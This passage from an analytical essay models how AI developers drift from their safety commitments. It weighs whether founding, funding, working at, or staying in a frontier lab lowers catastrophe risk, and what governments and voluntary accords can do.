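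Only the difference between developers matters, as the objection says, but equal pressure need not produce equal drift. A company that promised little and spent little on safety has less to give up. If the careful developer's risk rises from 6% to 9% while its rival's rises only from 10% to 11%, the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2, and r in the model is 0.5. That is a good reason to use a positive r, but not to ignore drift.

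#### Early benefits survive

A developer that drifts in its sixth year has still published five years of safety research. Other companies may have copied its safety framework, and its support may have helped pass a law. If 1 of the 4 points comes from this early work, only the other 3 depend on the developer keeping its commitments. At a 20% drift rate, the net result is again +0.5.

Setting r to 0.25 gives the same result, because a benefit already secured and an advantage that survives drift enter the formula in the same way. Someone who uses early research to justify a positive r shouldn't also count that research as a separate benefit.

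Some early benefits are also less durable than they look. Nobody can withdraw a published technique, but it may fail on much stronger models. Companies that copy a framework can also copy its later weakening. A law is probably the most durable of the three because the developer can't repeal it alone, although the developer can lobby to weaken it.

It is also unclear how many of these benefits require being at the very front. Amodei notes that his race to the top still works to some extent when the careful company isn't the leader. A developer that mainly wanted to publish research and set an example could therefore stay somewhat behind the frontier, giving up part of D and perhaps avoiding more of C.

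#### The cost also comes early

Early benefits only partly answer the objection from drift, because a new developer also does much of its damage early. Once it has shown that a method works, or frightened a larger company into buying more chips, it can't undo this by shutting down. The formula therefore multiplies D, but not C, by persistence.

A faster race in the early years may make little difference in the end. If a shortage of chips or electricity later sets the pace for everyone, much of the early speed-up will have disappeared by the time AI is dangerous, and C will be smaller than it seemed. But C would be smaller whether or not a developer drifts, so this helps the argument for entry without making drift any less of a problem.

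#### A developer can leave or reform

In the basic model, a developer that has drifted never recovers, but even a small chance of recovery would improve the net result considerably. Suppose a drifted developer has a 5% chance each year of becoming careful again, perhaps after an accident or a change of leadership. With a drift rate of 20%, the chance that the developer is careful after eight years rises from 17% to 28%, and the net result rises from −0.3 to +0.1.

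Somebody has to notice drift before it can be corrected. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to fully identify 64% of the material changes to their safety frameworks. The figure falls to 30% if an account only has to mention the type of commitment involved. By the stricter standard, the accounts failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Outsiders would probably take longer to notice a change in a company's practices than a change in its written framework.

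Leaving the race is harder than reforming. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. But a company that has drifted is less likely to reach that conclusion, because its leaders will have got used to finding reasons to continue. The Chicago economists' model also shows why a company might stay in a race it considers a bad bet. If others cause a catastrophe, the company suffers whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

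#### Dangerous AI may arrive soon

With three years to go, a 15% drift rate leaves a net benefit of about 1.5 points. Recent forecasts make a period this short plausible. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group shortened its forecasts slightly again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

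Short timelines help an established developer much more than a new one. Anthropic took about three years from its founding to reach the frontier. A company founded now might need as long, and by then it could be too late to influence the first very dangerous systems. A shorter wait would improve the new company's persistence but reduce D.

The yearly drift rate could also be much higher in a short, intense race. Most of the changes to promises compared earlier happened within a period of about a year and a half, when several companies had models of similar strength. At a yearly drift rate of 40%, the chance of staying careful for three years is 22%, which is lower than the chance of staying careful for eight years at 15%. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon should therefore not use a drift rate from a calmer period.

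#### Some reversals are learning

A drift rate based on broken promises will be too high if some of the promises were mistakes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, but noted that the original rules may have been badly designed.

Tremblay Boire (2014) similarly argued, based on a pilot study of 52 Canadian charities, that the conditions that make mission drift more likely can also lead proactive organisations to improve their missions. If an observer counts reversals at 20% a year, but half of those reversals reflect learning rather than drift, the true drift rate is 10% and the net result is +0.7 instead of −0.3.

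That is a large correction, so it needs evidence from each case. The loss of Anthropic's pause commitment, for example, is hard to count as learning. The count of reversals can also be too low, because it misses unannounced changes in practice.

A developer may also never have been as careful as it seemed. If there is a one-in-five chance of this, persistence falls by a fifth, and at a drift rate of 15% the net result drops from +0.1 to −0.1. An error of this size can therefore reverse the conclusion near the break-even point. A supporter can use the model to identify which assumptions the case for entry needs, but the record isn't good enough to establish them.

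### Founding a developer and staying in the race

A developer that already exists has caused part of its race cost and cannot undo it. Suppose it opened with eight years to go and is still careful after five. If the risk of drift is 15% a year, it has a 61% chance of staying careful for the last three years, so its expected benefit is about 2.5 points. If 0.4 of the original 1 point of race cost lies ahead, staying is worth about +2.1 points, whereas founding the company was worth only +0.1.

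A person can therefore consistently think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that Anthropic should now stay at the frontier. Five careful years are also evidence that a developer's drift rate is low. If the annual rate was equally likely to be 5% or 25% at the start, those five years raise the chance that it is 5% from 50% to 77%.

All this assumes that the developer is still careful. If it has drifted and kept none of its advantage, staying has no benefit and adds another 0.4 points of risk. With r at 0.25, though, staying is still worth +0.6. The decision depends on what the developer is like now, so supporters of an existing company should spend less effort defending its founding and more on finding out how it currently behaves.

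Gan's figures show a similar contrast between entering and staying, although he doesn't draw it himself. With two companies racing, the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Adding a third that does almost no capability research makes it 57%, so even an extremely restrained newcomer slightly raises the risk. If the third company is already racing, the chance is 75%, and the same restraint lowers it to 57%.

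Part of this result comes from Gan's assumptions. He assumes that when a third company enters, each of the other two counts only a third of the danger it causes instead of half, and he gives the newcomer no credit for better safety methods. The model also implies that a company already in the race would do slightly better to close than to restrain itself, since closing would bring the risk back to 53%. But that is true only if its chips and staff leave the race too, and the staff might not. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff were ready to carry on at Microsoft.

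A leader can be careful for only so long before a competitor overtakes it, which also limits the value of staying at the frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that pauses alone while a follower six months behind keeps going, and the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. That figure largely reflects an assumption about how quickly the follower catches up. Still, it fits the general point that a careful company can use its lead only once, so a company that uses the year on a minor danger won't have that time for a major one.

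Founders may tell themselves that they can always leave if the company drifts, but staying will be easier to justify than founding was. By then, much of the downside of entering will already have happened, the remaining wait will be short, and staying will look like a good bet to anyone who thinks the company is even moderately better than its rivals. A founder who relies on the option to leave should therefore decide at the start what would count as drift, and give someone else the power to judge whether it has happened.

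### Who is deciding

#### Founders

Drift weakens the case for entry most for founders, because they have the longest wait and must count all the risk that their entry adds by intensifying the race. They also have the best chance to reduce drift, since they choose the legal form and write the first contracts before any investor can object. Over eight years, cutting drift from 15% to 10% a year raises the net benefit from +0.1 to +0.7 points. To gain as much without reducing drift, the developer would need to be able to cut the risk by 6.3 points instead of 4.

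Founders' estimates of drift have a weakness, which is that founders have to predict their own behaviour. A founder who is sincere today will find it hard to believe they have a 15% chance each year of becoming less careful, even after watching other sincere founders change. An outsider's estimate is likely to be better.

#### Funders

An early donor or investor may decide whether the company exists, and so has to weigh the same considerations as the founder, usually with less control afterwards. The money is hard to get back once the company has spent it on chips. It makes sense for donors and investors to pay in stages, or to ask for protections that an outside body can enforce.

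If the developer could easily raise the same money elsewhere, a later investor's decision changes neither D nor C very much, and may matter only through the conditions attached to the money. An investor who asks for more control in return for profit could raise the drift rate. Someone who mainly wants to reduce risk may do more good by paying for independent testing, which helps outsiders notice drift at every company.

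#### Employees

An employee can decide each year whether to stay, so they don't have to trust a company for eight years. At a drift rate of 15% a year, a developer that is careful today has an 85% chance of still being careful in a year. But the kind of work matters a great deal. A safety researcher who publishes useful results produces a benefit that survives later drift, whereas an engineer who makes the models more capable adds to the race immediately, for a benefit that depends on how the company behaves years later. The same drift rate can therefore justify taking the safety job and refusing the engineering one.

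The freedom to leave is worth less than it seems if the employee's judgement changes along with the company's. Friends at work, unvested shares and a habit of defending the employer make it easier to accept each small change. Before joining, an employee could list the changes that would be a reason to resign and show the list to a friend who doesn't work there.

#### Governments

Governments can try to change how the other companies behave, whereas the argument for entry takes that behaviour as given. In Gan's model, an extreme limit on all three companies lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. One company adopting the same limit alone achieves only 27% of that reduction. The exact numbers depend on his assumptions. A rule for all companies would also protect the public if the most careful one drifted.

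Voluntary agreements don't go that far. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk through better safety work but wouldn't slow the race, since each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

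Lifland wants governments to be able to block the release and internal use of dangerous models. He expects this to bring "many huge problems", including disputed judgements about risk, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. The Chicago economists suggest a publicly supported project that would put safety ahead of speed and encourage private companies to be more cautious.

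A public project could drift as well, for instance if a new government put beating China above everything else. Laws can also weaken, as California's did before it passed. A government choosing between a careful company and a binding rule should estimate how much each is likely to drift. The rule has an advantage because changing it usually takes a public vote, while a company can change its policy in a private meeting.
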